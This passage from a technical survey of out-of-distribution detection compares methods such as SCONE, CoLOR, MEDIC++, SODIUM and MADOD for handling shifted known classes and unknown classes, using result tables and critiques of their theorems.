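The approximation makes detection easy by treating the deer's links to the vehicles as zero. Wang and Li also analyse the case where the unknown image has the same style as the shifted ones, as a deer in snow would. The error on shifted inputs is then zero for any positive $a$ and $b$, because one direction captures the weather and another is left for the class. But their measure of detection is the distance between unknown inputs and ordinary ones, so it doesn't show whether a detector would reject shifted inputs too. With $a = b = 0.05$, their formulas put the sunny vehicles at about −0.38 on the weather direction, the snowy vehicles at 0.27 and the snowy deer at 0.90, up to a common factor. The snowy vehicles are about halfway between the sunny vehicles and the deer, so a detector based on distance from sunny images may well reject them.

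Wang and Li trained on the same kind of CIFAR-10 mixture for 1,000 epochs and then fine-tuned on the labelled images for 20 epochs, whereas SCONE starts from a trained classifier and runs for 100 epochs. Wang and Li score an input by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the features of the labelled images.

| Unknown inputs | Accuracy on shifted inputs, SCONE (%) | Accuracy on shifted inputs, graph method (%) | FPR95, SCONE (%) | FPR95, graph method (%) |
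|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.69 | 86.62 | 10.86 | 0.13 |
| LSUN-C | 84.58 | 85.88 | 10.23 | 1.76 |
| Textures | 85.56 | 81.40 | 37.15 | 12.05 |

Detection is far better on all three sets, but accuracy on Textures drops by four points. The method is also 1 to 1.5 points less accurate on ordinary images. Wang and Li report an average improvement in FPR95 of 8.34 points over five sets, which are these three plus Places365 and LSUN-R. That average implies a total improvement of 41.7 points. The improvements on the first three sets already add up to 44.3, so the method must have been slightly worse than SCONE on Places365 and LSUN-R combined.

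They set the threshold for FPR95 using ordinary images, as SCONE does. In their plot of nearest-neighbour distances for the SVHN mixture, the noisy images lie close to the ordinary ones and well away from the house numbers. This is encouraging, but house numbers and noisy photographs have little style in common, so they are easier to separate than the hard case of the deer in snow.

### Asking a person to label a few images

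All of these methods rely on an assumption about what an unfamiliar cluster in the wild data is. WOODS treats it as unknown, while SCONE and the graph method can treat it as known if it is close enough to the training images. A person can tell which assumption is right by looking at one image from a pure cluster. Clusters in real data are less pure, so the practical problem is choosing which images to show.

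Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, choose them by their gradients. The method first trains a classifier on the labelled data and computes the average gradient $\bar{g}$ of its loss. For each wild image $\tilde{x}_i$, it treats the predicted label as correct and computes the gradient $g_i$. It then finds the unit vector $v$ along which the differences $g_i - \bar{g}$ are largest overall, and gives each image the score

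$$\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar{g})^\top v\big)^2.$$

A high score means that the image would change the classifier in an unusual way. Both snowy cars and deer should score high. The method doesn't need the score to distinguish between them, because a person will do that.

The score can miss confident mistakes, though. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the assumed label. If the network classifies a deer as a car with probability 0.98, that difference is tiny, and the deer gets a score similar to that of an ordinary car in sunlight unless its features are unusually large.

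The paper considers three rules for choosing $k$ images to label. The first takes the images with the $k$ highest scores. The second takes those closest to a threshold below which, say, 95% of the ordinary labelled data fall, and the third combines the two. The highest-scoring images are the most clearly unusual, but if they are nearly all deer, most of the labels add little about snow. Images near the threshold are more ambiguous, but many of them will be ordinary images much like those already in the training set.

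*AHA* (2024), by Bai, Zhang and Nowak, instead labels inputs from the region where shifted known-class inputs and unknown-class inputs are about equally common, because labels there are more informative. If wild images are ranked by an OOD score, nine out of ten unusual images near the top might be deer, and learning whether the next one is a deer or a vehicle provides 0.47 bits of information on average. Where the two are balanced, it provides a full bit. If the proportion of deer rises steadily with the score, the balance point is also the threshold that separates the two groups with the fewest mistakes. A learner can look for it by labelling a few images at one score and moving up or down according to the majority. *ASAT* (2025) also uses human feedback, but only for detection, adapting both the score and the threshold.

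In the gradient-based method, the annotator gives each selected image a known class or marks it as belonging to none. Training then minimises

$$R_{\text{class}}(\text{ordinary},\, \text{labelled shifted}) + c\, R_{\text{detect}}(\text{ordinary},\, \text{labelled unknown}),$$

where the first term is cross-entropy, the second is a smooth loss for telling the two groups apart, and $c$ sets the balance. A team can repeat the selection, labelling and training until the budget runs out.

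The classifier learns from the snowy images that a person has labelled as cars, but the detection term leaves them out and uses only ordinary images as examples to accept. If deer mostly appear in snow, the detector could learn to reject snowy images. Adding the labelled shifted images to the examples to accept would be a simple remedy and need no further labels.

The paper also bounds the classifier's error on shifted inputs. The bound falls as the number of labelled shifted images grows, and as their gradients become more similar to those of ordinary images. But the informal version of the bound also includes twice the largest possible loss, so it holds for any classifier and gives no reason to expect a low error.

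The measured gains are more persuasive. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, Bai and colleagues report accuracy on shifted inputs 5.82 points higher than SCONE's and an average FPR95 15.16 points lower. In SCONE's own results, its FPR95 averages 19.3% over five sets of unknown inputs. If Bai and colleagues averaged over the same five sets, their method's FPR95 is about 4%.

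## Adapting to a target domain that contains unknown classes

Domain adaptation, like learning from wild data, trains on labelled source data (sunny streets) and unlabelled target data (winter footage) together, whereas methods that update a model during use often no longer have the source data. In the classic closed-set version, both domains contain the same classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation in Ordinal Regression* (2021) distinguishes the other versions by how the class lists differ. In partial adaptation, the target lacks some source classes, and in open-set adaptation, it has extra ones. Universal adaptation allows both, so the winter footage could contain a new class, such as deer, and lack a source class, such as buses.

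### Aligning vehicles without aligning deer

Closed-set methods often train a network until its features have the same distribution in both domains. They train a domain classifier to distinguish source features from target features, and they train the feature network to make that classifier fail. If a tenth of the winter images show deer and the source has none, an exact match between the two distributions forces the features of the deer to coincide with those of vehicles, and no later threshold can separate them.

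Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, give the feature network a second option. Their classifier has an extra output for "unknown". Let $p$ be the probability it gives that output for a target image. The adversarial loss is

$$L(p) = -t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-t}{p(1-p)},$$

with $t = 0.5$. The classifier minimises this loss, which pulls $p$ towards 0.5 for every target image. The feature network maximises it, so it lowers $p$ when $p$ is below 0.5 and raises it when $p$ is above. An image that starts at 0.4 moves towards the known classes, and one that starts at 0.6 moves towards rejection. With $t = 1$ the feature network could only lower $p$, and the method would align everything.

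The side of the boundary an image starts on depends on how much it already resembles the source, so a snowy car can start on the wrong side and training will push it further. In experiments on office objects, accuracy averaged over all classes including "unknown" was almost always higher than accuracy on the known classes alone. Saito and colleagues take this to mean that the network rejected many known-class images as unknown. *Attract or Distract* (2019), which builds on the same adversarial step, describes the boundary that step learns as only rough.

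The Universal Adaptation Network (UAN; You et al., 2019) instead weights each image by how likely it is to belong to a shared class. *Adversarial Reweighting with α-Power Maximization for Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes the criterion as a combination of the prediction's entropy and the image's similarity to the other domain. If the weights were perfect, they would exclude the deer from the alignment and leave a closed-set problem. But a network can be confident about a deer and unsure about a snowy car, as in the invented logits earlier, and the weights then favour aligning the deer over the car. *Unveiling Class-Labeling Structure for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2020) found that UAN's domain-similarity measure separated shared from unshared source classes poorly. A successor, CMU, adds confidence and the agreement of several classifiers to the criterion, which may improve the weights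 but still relies on the predictions of a network trained on the source.

### Estimating the unknown share when known classes don't shift

Neither mechanism comes with a guarantee that it will align the right images. Most of the provable results come from positive-unlabelled learning, where the learner has examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class and something else. For the road camera, treat all vehicles as the one known class. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the target that belongs to the unknown class. If the known inputs keep their distribution $p_s$, the target density is

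$$p_t(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_s(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{new}}(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)} \geq 1-\alpha.$$

The two sides are equal wherever the unknown class never appears, so the smallest value of the ratio gives $1-\alpha$. Suppose the source contains 70% cars and 30% trucks, and the target 63% cars, 27% trucks and 10% deer. The ratio is 0.9 for both cars and trucks, which gives the correct $\alpha$ of 0.1. This requires that the unknown class isn't itself a mixture of the known class and something else, a condition called irreducibility. Otherwise the ratio never falls as low as $1-\alpha$, and the estimate of $\alpha$ is too small.

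The learner usually estimates the ratio with a domain discriminator, a classifier trained to tell source images from target images. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its output gives the ratio exactly, and inputs with the highest ratios are the most likely to be unknown.

Now suppose the known class shifts, with a source of 95% sunny vehicles and 5% snowy vehicles, and a target of 40% sunny vehicles, 50% snowy vehicles and 10% deer. The smallest target-to-source ratio is $0.40/0.95 = 0.42$, which implies an unknown share of 58% instead of the true 10%. The ranking is still correct in principle, because the ratio is 10 for snowy vehicles and infinite for deer. But with equal numbers of source and target images, the ideal discriminator gives snowy vehicles a 0.91 probability of coming from the target and deer a probability of 1. A small error can reverse that order, and errors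 on the deer are likely because there are five times as many snowy vehicles in the target, so classifying those correctly reduces the loss more.

*Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) illustrates this with a linear discriminator on two-dimensional data. The discriminator mainly separates the known subgroups whose proportions have changed, and the unknown class does not end up furthest from the boundary. A different linear classifier could have isolated the unknown class in the same data.

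### What "background" means and which assumptions suffice

Chaudhari and colleagues extend that work to several known classes and larger networks. They use "background" to mean the known classes as a whole, not the scenery behind an object. Background shift is any difference between source and target in the joint distribution of known-class inputs and labels, including changes in the mix of subtypes within a class. They assume coverage and separability. Coverage means that every kind of known-class input in the target can also occur in the source. Separability means that some available classifier can distinguish the unknown class from the known classes in both source and target without error.

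Coverage settles the earlier choice between the snow world and the deer world, but it isn't enough by itself. In the counterexample behind Chaudhari and colleagues' impossibility result, the source contains two rare types of input, and the target consists of equal shares of both. In one world the first type is known and the second unknown, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both worlds satisfy coverage and produce identical data. Requiring that the unknown class never look like anything in the source rules out both worlds. Under the two assumptions together, everything the source could contain is known and everything else is unknown.

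They also show how to find the unknown class. Let $R$ be the share of the target that a detector rejects, and $f$ the share of the target's known-class inputs that it rejects. Its error at telling known from unknown inputs in the target is then exactly

$$\alpha - R + 2(1-\alpha)f.$$

Measuring $f$ requires labels. However, if the detector rejects nothing that the source could contain, coverage implies that $f = 0$. The error is then $\alpha - R$, so the best such detector is the one that rejects the most target inputs. Separability ensures that one of these detectors reaches $R = \alpha$.

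This is the WOODS problem without its constraint on labels. When coverage holds, however, the labelled data include some snowy cars, which limit what the detector can reject.

With finite data, the detector must be allowed to reject a small share $\beta$ of source inputs. Wald and Saria therefore replace exact coverage with a weaker assumption, "scarcity of unicorns", under which events rare in the source stay fairly rare among the target's known inputs. Their bound on the extra error has one term for how far the assumption fails, another for setting $\beta$ too high, and others that shrink with more data and grow with the model's flexibility.

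Even a small $\beta$ can allow many mistaken rejections. At $\beta = 0.01$, a flexible detector in the example above can reject all the deer and also a fifth of the snowy vehicles, because that fifth makes up only 1% of the source. Half of its rejections would then be mistakes. If only 1% of the source images showed snow, it could reject every snowy vehicle. A few snowy training images are therefore enough to satisfy coverage formally, but they do little to prevent the detector from rejecting snowy vehicles.

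These results are possible because the learner has access to target data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves its impossibility theorems for a learner that never sees the unknown class, though it finds that some of the theorems' conditions may fail in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that several negative results become positive if one sample size no longer has to suffice for every case.

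### CoLOR step by step

Chaudhari and colleagues call their method CoLOR. It has five steps:

1. Split the source and target data into training and validation parts.
2. Build a network with shared features, one output for each known class, and several novelty outputs. Each novelty output corresponds to a guess $\hat\alpha$ at the unknown share. The experiments use ten guesses from 0.02 to 0.45.
3. Train the class outputs with cross-entropy on the source labels. Train each novelty output $g$ to accept source images while rejecting at least a share $\hat\alpha$ of the target.
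4. On the validation data, discard every novelty output that rejects 1% or more of the source images.
5. Of those that remain, keep the one that rejects the most target images.

With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, the third step solves this problem for each guess:

$$\min\; \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{source}} \log\big(1+e^{g(x)}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{\text{target}} \sigma(g(x)) \geq \hat\alpha.$$

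One equation in the paper reverses the inequality, but its simplified version and Wald and Saria's method both require at least this share. Training enforces each constraint with a multiplier, as in WOODS.

The theory suggests the opposite arrangement, which maximises target rejections under a limit on source rejections. Wald and Saria tried training the network this way and got poor results. This arrangement labels every target image as unknown, and the network overfits to those labels, most of which are wrong, whereas the label "not unknown" is correct for every source image. Steps 4 and 5 apply the theoretical rule to held-out data.

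Suppose the output for $\hat\alpha = 0.10$ rejects 0.4% of the source validation images and 10% of the target images, while the output for $\hat\alpha = 0.15$ rejects 3% and 15%. CoLOR keeps the first output and discards the second. The 10% rejection rate on the target also serves as an estimate of the share of target images that belong to unknown classes.

### The theorem about large models

Wald and Saria's bound is of little use for networks flexible enough to fit any labels, so Chaudhari and colleagues analyse a simplified version of their rule for that case. Their theorem assumes one known class and a linear model with more dimensions than training examples. The source inputs cluster around a point $\mu$, the target's known inputs around $-\mu$, and the unknown inputs around $-\eta$, all with Gaussian noise. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, a domain discriminator's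 AUROC is below 0.5 with high probability, while the constrained rule's is above 0.9. It covers only detection and leaves accuracy on the known classes to earlier theory.

The conditions are extreme. Combined, they force the unknown share below 1 in 65,536, whereas it averages 7% to 16% in the experiments.

More seriously, the theorem does not appear to hold as stated. Both rules choose the shortest weight vector that meets their constraints. The discriminator must score every target example at 1 or more and every source example at −1 or less. The constrained rule relaxes the second limit to 0, so it allows every weight vector that the discriminator allows. That includes the bad solution in the paper's proof, which separates the known inputs along $\mu$ and memorises the noise in each unknown example.

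The conditions allow a case with 100,000 target examples, one of them unknown, $\|\mu\| = 150$ and $\|\eta\| = 0.055$. Memorising the unknown example takes a weight vector of length about 1, while using the real novelty direction $\eta$ takes one of length about $1/0.055 \approx 18$. The constrained rule therefore memorises too, and ranks new unknown inputs below shifted known ones. The proof seems to go wrong where it averages over the target examples, because it gives $\eta$ the same weight as $\mu$ even though hardly any examples are unknown.

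This leaves CoLOR without a valid guarantee for the large networks it is meant for. It doesn't affect the argument from coverage and separability, or Wald and Saria's bound for less flexible models. It also doesn't undermine CoLOR's experiments, since CoLOR uses held-out data to choose among its outputs, and memorised examples don't help there.

### Results under background shift

The experiments use three datasets. In SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the known classes are groups of indoor scenes and the unknown ones are natural landscapes. The shift changes the proportions of subtypes, such as bakeries and banquet halls within "shopping and dining". CIFAR-100 has a similar shift among kinds of animals and flowers. In Amazon Reviews, the classes are product categories and the shift changes the balance of positive and negative reviews.

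In the table, PULSE is the label-shift method of Garg and colleagues, and ARPL is an open-set method that uses no target data.

| Method | SUN397 AUROC | SUN397 OSCR | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 OSCR | Amazon AUROC | Amazon OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Saito and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| PULSE | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
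| ARPL | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| CoLOR | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

CoLOR is clearly best on SUN397, where it had the highest AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. On the other two datasets, it detects unknown classes slightly or moderately better than the alternatives but has no advantage in OSCR, the joint measure. PULSE, ARPL and Saito and colleagues' method all have higher OSCR than CoLOR on CIFAR-100.

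The effect of the shift itself is easiest to see in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of the inputs flagged as unknown really are unknown. A random ranking would score about 0.07 on SUN397, the share of unknown images. Without background shift, the domain discriminator scores 1.00 and CoLOR 0.99. With the shift, the discriminator falls to 0.54 and CoLOR only to 0.91. This is good evidence for the account of why discriminators fail. OSCR falls too, from 0.86 to 0.68 for the discriminator and from 0.92 to 0.81 for CoLOR. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main comparison gives the discriminator an OSCR of 0.99 without shift, which matches the results for CLIP features rather than for the ResNet-50 used here.)

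On SUN397, CoLOR also correctly labelled 83% of the target images from known classes, compared with 72% for a classifier trained only on the source. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this gain to the features shared between the two tasks. But CAC, an open-set method that uses no target data, reached 85%, so the gain may not require target data. With CLIP features, the source-only classifier reached 97% and CoLOR reached 98%.

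CoLOR's advantage in detection is largest when the unknown class is rare. Other methods catch up once it makes up more than about 30% of the target, and all of them failed when it was below 1%.

The experiments ensure coverage by using the same subtypes in the source and target, in different proportions. They don't include noise, weather or a change from photographs to sketches, so they provide no evidence about a target with snow when the source has none.

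### Checking the assumptions in practice

Chaudhari and colleagues checked separability by training a classifier with the true labels of the unknown class, and regarded scores above 0.98 as ideal. Amazon Reviews scored lower, yet CoLOR still had the best detection there, so the method tolerates some overlap. A team deploying the method won't have these labels, but it can treat one of its known classes as unknown and see whether the method detects it. Chaudhari and colleagues recommend this check for choosing the range of guesses. The check tests separability only for unknown classes that resemble the hidden one, and it doesn't test coverage.

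Coverage can't be checked with unlabelled data. Wald and Saria point out that estimating their shift term requires a sample of known-class inputs from the target, which someone has to pick out. The easiest check is probably to look at a random sample of the rejected images. If many show snowy cars, either coverage has failed or $\beta$ is too high for the amount of snow in the source. The team can tell which by counting the snowy images in the training set. If there are some, a lower $\beta$ or more labelled snowy images may help, but if there are none, no value of $\beta$ will make the detector accept snowy cars for the right reason.

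## Training on several domains to meet unseen domains and unknown classes

A team preparing for its first winter may have no snowy images, labelled or unlabelled, but it may have labelled images of streets in sun, in rain and at night. Training on all three shows the network several ways a car's appearance can change, in the hope that it will also tolerate snow. Open-set domain generalisation also requires the network to reject objects from unknown classes, such as deer.

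The learner receives labelled images from $S$ source domains, all belonging to a set of known classes $\mathcal{C}$. The target domain has a different input distribution, and its labels come from $\mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{U}$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of unknown classes disjoint from $\mathcal{C}$. For each target image, the learner should either predict the correct class in $\mathcal{C}$ or reject the image. Training uses no target data, not even unlabelled images.

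*Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning* (Shu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studies a harder variant in which each source domain has its own class set $\mathcal{C}_s$, and the known classes are the union of these sets. The sunny streets might contain no buses and the rainy ones no trucks. A network could then learn that rain is evidence against "truck", which would be useless or harmful in other domains.

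### The usual test

Many papers use PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) in the four styles mentioned earlier. Office-Home has 15,588 images of 65 classes, also in four domains. Researchers train on three domains with one or more classes removed, then test on the fourth domain with all the classes. They repeat this with each domain as the target and average the results. They usually report accuracy on the target's known classes together with the H-score, and some also report OSCR.

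Unlike in many full-spectrum tests, the known and unknown images come from the same domain, so a detector gains nothing by noticing the style.

The choice of unknown classes differs between papers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*, sort the classes alphabetically and remove the last ones, so the only unknown class on PACS is "person". Wang, Zhao and Chen (2024), in *MADOD*, change the unknown class from run to run until at least 40% of the classes have been used as unknown.

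The H-score also needs a threshold chosen without target data. SWAD, a method for finding weights in a flat region of the loss, had a higher OSCR on PACS than plain training on the pooled source domains (82.20 compared with 79.97) but a much lower H-score (71.55 compared with 77.18). A ranking by H-score therefore partly measures how well a preset threshold suits each method.

### DAML trains one network per domain

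DAML, the method of Shu and colleagues, trains a separate network for each source domain and combines them as an ensemble. To give each network some experience of the other domains, it blends features $z_s$ and labels $y_s$ from all of them:

$$\lambda \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha), \qquad z^{\text{mix}} = \sum_s \lambda_s z_s, \qquad y^{\text{mix}} = \sum_s \lambda_s y_s.$$

A car in sunshine, a bus in rain and a truck at night, mixed with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, become one training example labelled 60% car, 30% bus and 10% truck. Ordinary mixup blends only two examples at a time, so it cannot mix three domains.

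DAML also uses distillation, which means training one network on the predictions of others. It runs each sunny image through the rain and night networks and trains the sunny network to match a randomly weighted average of their outputs. This should matter most when the domains have different classes, because the sunny network can learn something about buses without labelled images of them.

The last component is meta-learning. In each round, DAML takes a trial step on a network's own domain, then measures the loss on data from other domains. It uses the losses from both the network's own domain and the other domains to update the original weights.

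This approach assumes that the unseen domain resembles some mix of the source domains. DAML trains without examples of unknown classes, so it depends on the ensemble being less confident about an unknown class, such as a deer, than about a known class in an unseen domain, such as a car in snow.

Shu and colleagues report that DAML beat earlier methods in unseen domains, but *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) found that simpler methods rival it. In Wang, Zhao and Chen's PACS experiments, DAML had an AUROC of 73.42 and an accuracy of 80.82%, while plain training had an AUROC of 80.12 and an accuracy of 84.48%. Using the best of three detection scores slightly favors plain training in the AUROC comparison, but doesn't affect the accuracy comparison.

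### Splitting the training tasks by domain and class

MEDIC and its 2026 extension, MEDIC++, address a different weakness. They use one-vs-all classifiers, one for each known class, which estimate the probability $p^k(x)$ that image $x$ belongs to class $k$. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$-\log p^y(x) - \min_{j \neq y} \log\big(1 - p^j(x)\big),$$

plus the usual cross-entropy of an ordinary classifier. The second term corrects only the wrong class that currently has the highest probability. At test time, the ordinary classifier picks a class, and the system rejects the image if that class's one-vs-all probability is below a threshold.

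The car classifier trains on one kind of positive example and many kinds of negative ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this pushes the boundary too close to the known cars, so that a snowy car falls outside it. They try to correct this by making training steps for different classes and domains agree.

Let $F$ and $G$ be the losses on two tasks, where a task is a batch of images from part of the training data. After a step of size $\alpha$ on the first task, the loss on the second is approximately

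$$G(\Theta - \alpha F') \approx G(\Theta) - \alpha\, F' \cdot G'.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient for cars is $(1, 0)$, the gradient for trucks is $(-0.5, 1)$, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The dot product is −0.5, so a gradient step on cars raises the truck loss by 0.05. Minimising $G$ after the step favours weights where the dot product is positive and a step on either task also lowers the other's loss, which is called gradient matching.

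Earlier methods matched gradients only between domains. MEDIC splits two domains by class as well, which gives four tasks, such as sunny cars ($F_1$), sunny trucks ($F_2$), rainy cars ($G_1$) and rainy trucks ($G_2$). It takes a trial step on sunny cars and rainy trucks together, then measures the loss on sunny trucks and rainy cars:

$$\min_\Theta\; F_1(\Theta) + G_2(\Theta) + \beta\big[F_2(\hat\Theta) + G_1(\hat\Theta)\big], \qquad \hat\Theta = \Theta - \alpha(F_1' + G_2').$$

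Expanding the bracket as before shows that the objective rewards four dot products:

$$F_1' \cdot F_2' + F_1' \cdot G_1' + G_2' \cdot F_2' + G_2' \cdot G_1'.$$

Each pair differs in class or in weather, but not both. The method therefore assumes that weights at which these familiar tasks agree will also suit a new domain.

MEDIC++ extends this to any number of tasks $t$. It divides them among $n$ consecutive steps and, after the last step, moves the original weights part of the way towards the final ones. If the steps are equal in size, the number of pairs of tasks that fall in different steps is $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2(1 - 1/n)$. The experiments use nine tasks, made by combining three groups of domains with three groups of classes. The table gives results on PACS.

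| Steps | Matched pairs | Accuracy (%) | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of nine tasks | 0 | 88.60 | 81.66 |
| Three steps of three tasks | 27 | 91.10 | 85.20 |
| Nine steps of one task | 36 | 86.56 | 77.27 |

The last row matches the most pairs but performs worst, probably because batch normalisation removes some of the difference between groups of classes when each batch contains only one group.

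Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that gradient matching holds for every sequence of steps, whereas earlier proofs showed this only on average over random orders. The new proof doesn't seem to work, because it treats the gradient at the later weights as a derivative with respect to the starting weights. For example, suppose there is a single weight $\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ in the first step and $\theta$ in the second. The second gradient is 1 regardless of the first step, so this order produces no matching, although the reverse order does. MEDIC++ draws its tasks in random order, so the earlier result about the average is enough.

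### What dualistic meta-learning gains

The next table compares methods on PACS, Digits-DG (four digit datasets, with six known and four unknown digits) and DomainNet (six domains, with 100 known and 245 unknown classes). Fish matches gradients only between domains.

| Method | PACS accuracy (%) | PACS H-score | PACS OSCR | Digits-DG OSCR | DomainNet OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.12 | 77.18 | 79.97 | 66.03 | 46.21 |
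| ARPL | 86.52 | 77.88 | 78.74 | 66.40 | 46.31 |
| Fish | 88.42 | 77.28 | 80.17 | 69.61 | 46.75 |
| SWAD | 89.40 | 71.55 | 82.20 | 68.47 | 47.52 |
| MEDIC | 89.81 | 83.03 | 84.85 | 71.15 | 47.72 |
| MEDIC++ | 91.10 | 83.55 | 85.20 | 73.76 | 48.05 |

MEDIC++ has the best OSCR on all three datasets, but its lead over plain training shrinks from 7.7 points on the digits to 1.8 on DomainNet, by far the largest of the three. On PACS, the strongest competing method is MVDG, which also uses meta-learning and scores 83.21.

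In ablations on PACS with the same optimiser and classifiers, splitting tasks by both domain and class gave an OSCR of 84.7, compared with 81.8 for random tasks, 81.7 for splitting by domain alone and 82.8 for splitting by class alone. Putting easily confused classes in different steps raised the score from 84.7 to 85.2. Without its one-vs-all classifiers, MEDIC++ reached only 82.4. On Office-Home, class-only versions of the methods consistently beat the domain-only versions, and with 30 known classes a class-only version beat MEDIC++ itself.

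Balanced boundaries are a less certain explanation for MEDIC++'s better performance. When the target was sketches, the one-vs-all classifiers of a plainly trained network had an average confidence of 75.59% on positive examples and 84.29% on negative ones. For MEDIC++, the averages were nearly equal, at 85.08% and 85.15%. But adding a penalty to plain training to make the outputs equal did not improve OSCR, which went from 81.0 to 80.6. Balance may therefore be a by-product of whatever makes MEDIC++ better.

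Wang and colleagues also tested the variant in which the source domains have different class sets, giving each domain four of the six known classes. They separately tested training on a single source domain. In this table, plain training includes the one-vs-all classifiers.

| Training data from PACS | Accuracy, plain (%) | Accuracy, MEDIC++ (%) | OSCR, plain | OSCR, MEDIC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
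| Three domains, six classes each | 87.4 | 91.1 | 81.0 | 85.2 |
| Three domains, four classes each | 79.5 | 85.4 | 70.1 | 78.4 |
| One domain, six classes | 59.0 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 64.2 |

The largest gain is in the last row, where there are no other domains to match and only the split by class remains, which agrees with the ablation. Training on several domains is still valuable in itself, because MEDIC++ is almost 19 points less accurate with one domain than with three, although it also has fewer training images then.

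### Mixing known classes to imitate unknown ones

DAML and MEDIC++ train the network without examples it should reject. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) creates such examples from the known classes. Its method, SODIUM, first trains an image-translation network with three parts. One encoder extracts a semantic factor $s$, which should determine the class. Another extracts a variation factor $v$, which should capture things like style and lighting. A decoder $D(s, v)$ turns the two back into an image.

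SODIUM uses this network to restyle images. Given a photo of a car in sunshine, it keeps $s$, draws a random $v$, and decodes the two into an image that should show the same car in conditions it was not photographed in. A penalty then pushes the classifier's features for the two images closer together.

To make a pseudo-unknown image, SODIUM takes two images from different classes and mixes their semantic factors:

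$$\hat{s} = \lambda_1 s_1 + \lambda_2 s_2, \qquad \hat{x} = D(\hat{s}, v).$$

A mixture that is mostly car may still look like a car, so the classifier should not learn to reject it. SODIUM therefore fits a Gaussian distribution to the semantic factors of each known class and keeps a mixture only if its density is low under all of these distributions. It then trains the classifier to minimise cross-entropy plus the restyling penalty and the two-margin energy loss described earlier, with the kept mixtures as outliers.

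DAML also blends classes, but it labels a mixture of car and bus as part car and part bus instead of unknown. These mixed labels also teach the network to be less confident, which reduces the practical difference between the two approaches.

SODIUM assumes that its encoders separate class from style. If they don't, restyling will change the class or leave some of the old style behind. It also assumes that real unknown classes resemble mixtures of known ones closely enough for what the model learns from the mixtures to apply to them.

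The experiments use PACS, VLCS (four photo collections with five shared classes) and ColoredMNIST. ColoredMNIST groups digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and gives them colours correlated with the group. The correlation is reversed in one domain. A quarter of all labels are deliberately wrong. The next table gives AUROC with energy as the score.

| Training | ColoredMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.39 | 80.12 | 72.04 |
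| With restyling | 67.29 | 80.91 | 72.46 |
| With restyling and pseudo-unknowns | 81.56 | 87.89 | 78.64 |

On the two photographic and artistic datasets, nearly all of the gain comes from the pseudo-unknown images. The SODIUM paper reports margins of about 12 to 13 points over its baselines on PACS and VLCS, but these are averages over four detectors, one of which often did worse than chance when applied to the baselines. If each method uses its best detector, the margins fall to 6.8 and 7.6 points.

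SODIUM's average accuracy on PACS was 85.91%, compared with 84.53% for plain training, but on VLCS it was two points lower. On the ColoredMNIST domain with reversed colours, it reached 67.07%, compared with 19.16% for the best baseline, so restyling helped the network to ignore colour. The wrong labels probably did less damage than usual because neither of the two added terms uses the class label, and a mislabelled 3 is still a known digit.

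Other work addresses label noise. *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) introduces HyProMeta, which uses class prototypes to find mislabelled images and divides its meta-learning tasks into clean and noisy ones. *EReLiFM* (2025) also applies meta-learning to this problem.

### Leaving out a known class in each task

MADOD uses real images as its pseudo-unknowns. In each training task, it picks one known class at random, for example trucks, and treats its images as unknown. It then proceeds as follows:

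1. Adapt the classifier's last layer to a few images of the remaining classes, using cross-entropy and a penalty on restyled copies like SODIUM's.
2. On new images, compute the classification loss and the energy loss. The energy loss pushes the remaining classes below a margin of about −10 and the trucks above one of about −8.
3. Update the feature network and the starting point of the last layer to reduce these losses, added over four tasks with different left-out classes.
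4. After the last task, freeze the features and retrain the last layer on all the known classes, including trucks.

The method assumes that features which distinguish one untaught class, such as trucks, from the known classes will also distinguish another, such as deer. The final retraining does not use an energy loss, so anything the network has learned about rejecting unknown classes must be in the features.

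The results on PACS agree with this. MADOD's AUROC was 88.68 with DDU, a detector that estimates the density of the features, but only 81.78 with energy and 81.20 with the softmax probability, close to the 81.07 of the best baseline, IRM with energy. Almost all of the gain therefore depends on the feature-based detector. The gain is still an achievement, because DDU scored only 55.59 on a plainly trained network. MADOD's AUROC was between 2.3 and 7.6 points higher than that of the best baseline on each of the four datasets, and its accuracy was similar to that of the baselines.

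Wang, Zhao and Chen also report that MADOD improved AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 8.48% to 20.81%. The upper figure is a relative gain on PACS, where AUPR rose 8.77 points from a baseline of 42.14 to 50.91. On VLCS, AUPR rose 4.97 points.

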